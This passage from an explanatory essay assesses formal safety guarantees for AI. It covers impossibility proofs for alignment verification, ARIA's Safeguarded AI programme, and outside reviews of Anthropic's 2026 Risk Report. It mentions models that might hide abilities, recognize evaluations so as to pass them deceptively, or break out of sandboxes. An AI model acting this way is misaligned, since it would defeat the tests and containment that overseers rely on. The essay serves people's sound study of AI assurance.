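Much of what people do with frontier models lies outside that boundary. Developers can formally verify the sandbox in which a general assistant runs, or a rule that it never sends money without approval, but not that its tax advice is sound or that it does not manipulate the person asking.

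### Two impossibility proofs

Some researchers argue that guarantees for very capable AI are impossible in principle. How far their theorems reach depends on the definitions.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use three:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
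- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem instance that a human can provably solve.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always gives an answer, and its task is to decide whether programs eventually stop. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A safe A can't answer that G stops, because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So G stops, and everyone who trusts A can prove it, but A cannot give that answer.

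The argument is valid, but it hardly affects assurance. A gate that returns "don't know" for G would block it, which does no harm because nobody needs to run G. A second verifier that assumes A is safe could certify G, although that verifier would fail on some other program. "Safe" here means truthful, and a system that never makes a false claim could still cause a flood. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all three properties together.

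*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as a set of acceptable input–output behaviors. A universal verifier must decide whether any given program's behavior is in the set. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can do this unless the set contains every behavior or none. Limiting the programs to finite machines does not help if a single verifier has to cover all of them.

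But a company needs to verify only one system, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can in principle verify one fixed finite system, though this may take a prohibitive amount of computation. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks verify such systems. A language model with a maximum input length is also a fixed finite system. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but a verifier may still prove some of those programs safe and reject the rest.

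The result about self-modification is more relevant. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. A gate can avoid this limit by accepting only changes that come with a proof, though it will refuse some harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such schemes as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, and supporters of guaranteed safe AI would make that sacrifice deliberately.

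### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the proposal through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The original 2024 plan was to run frontier AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

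ARIA has since given up much of this plan. It had intended to pay a team to develop specialized AI for the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who later replaced him as director, writes that £18 million moved from this work to the tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

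The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme gives another reason for dropping a planned round of industrial projects. The plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but the pace of progress proved this assumption wrong. Open availability is a serious problem because a gatekeeper can stop an AI system only if the system's owner chooses to use it. The programme has turned to protecting the potential targets of AI systems that run without a gatekeeper.

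Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, with targets that range from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's call for proposals described eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results of each. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some continuing theoretical work on AI itself, including a project at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

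AI's ability to write proofs has improved faster than the programme expected, which answers one common criticism. But Dickson had granted that AI would probably help with proofs, and predicted that the bottleneck would be models and specifications. Ammann agrees that getting these right for a real system remains "genuinely hard".

### What frontier developers rely on

Frontier developers currently support their claims of safety with tests, monitoring and judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a long section to misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on claims such as these:

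- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. The safeguards include monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. "Unlikely" and "probably" are estimates without formal verification. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Dalrymple and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a deceptive system could pass tests by recognizing them.

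Outside reviewers found the argument weak but did not reject its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

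The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

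Formal verification could already strengthen parts of such an argument. A sandbox is ordinary software with a fairly clear specification, and a proof that a model cannot break out of it through a software flaw would support the claim about safeguards. But nobody has yet written a specification that a verifier could use to check the claim about hidden abilities.
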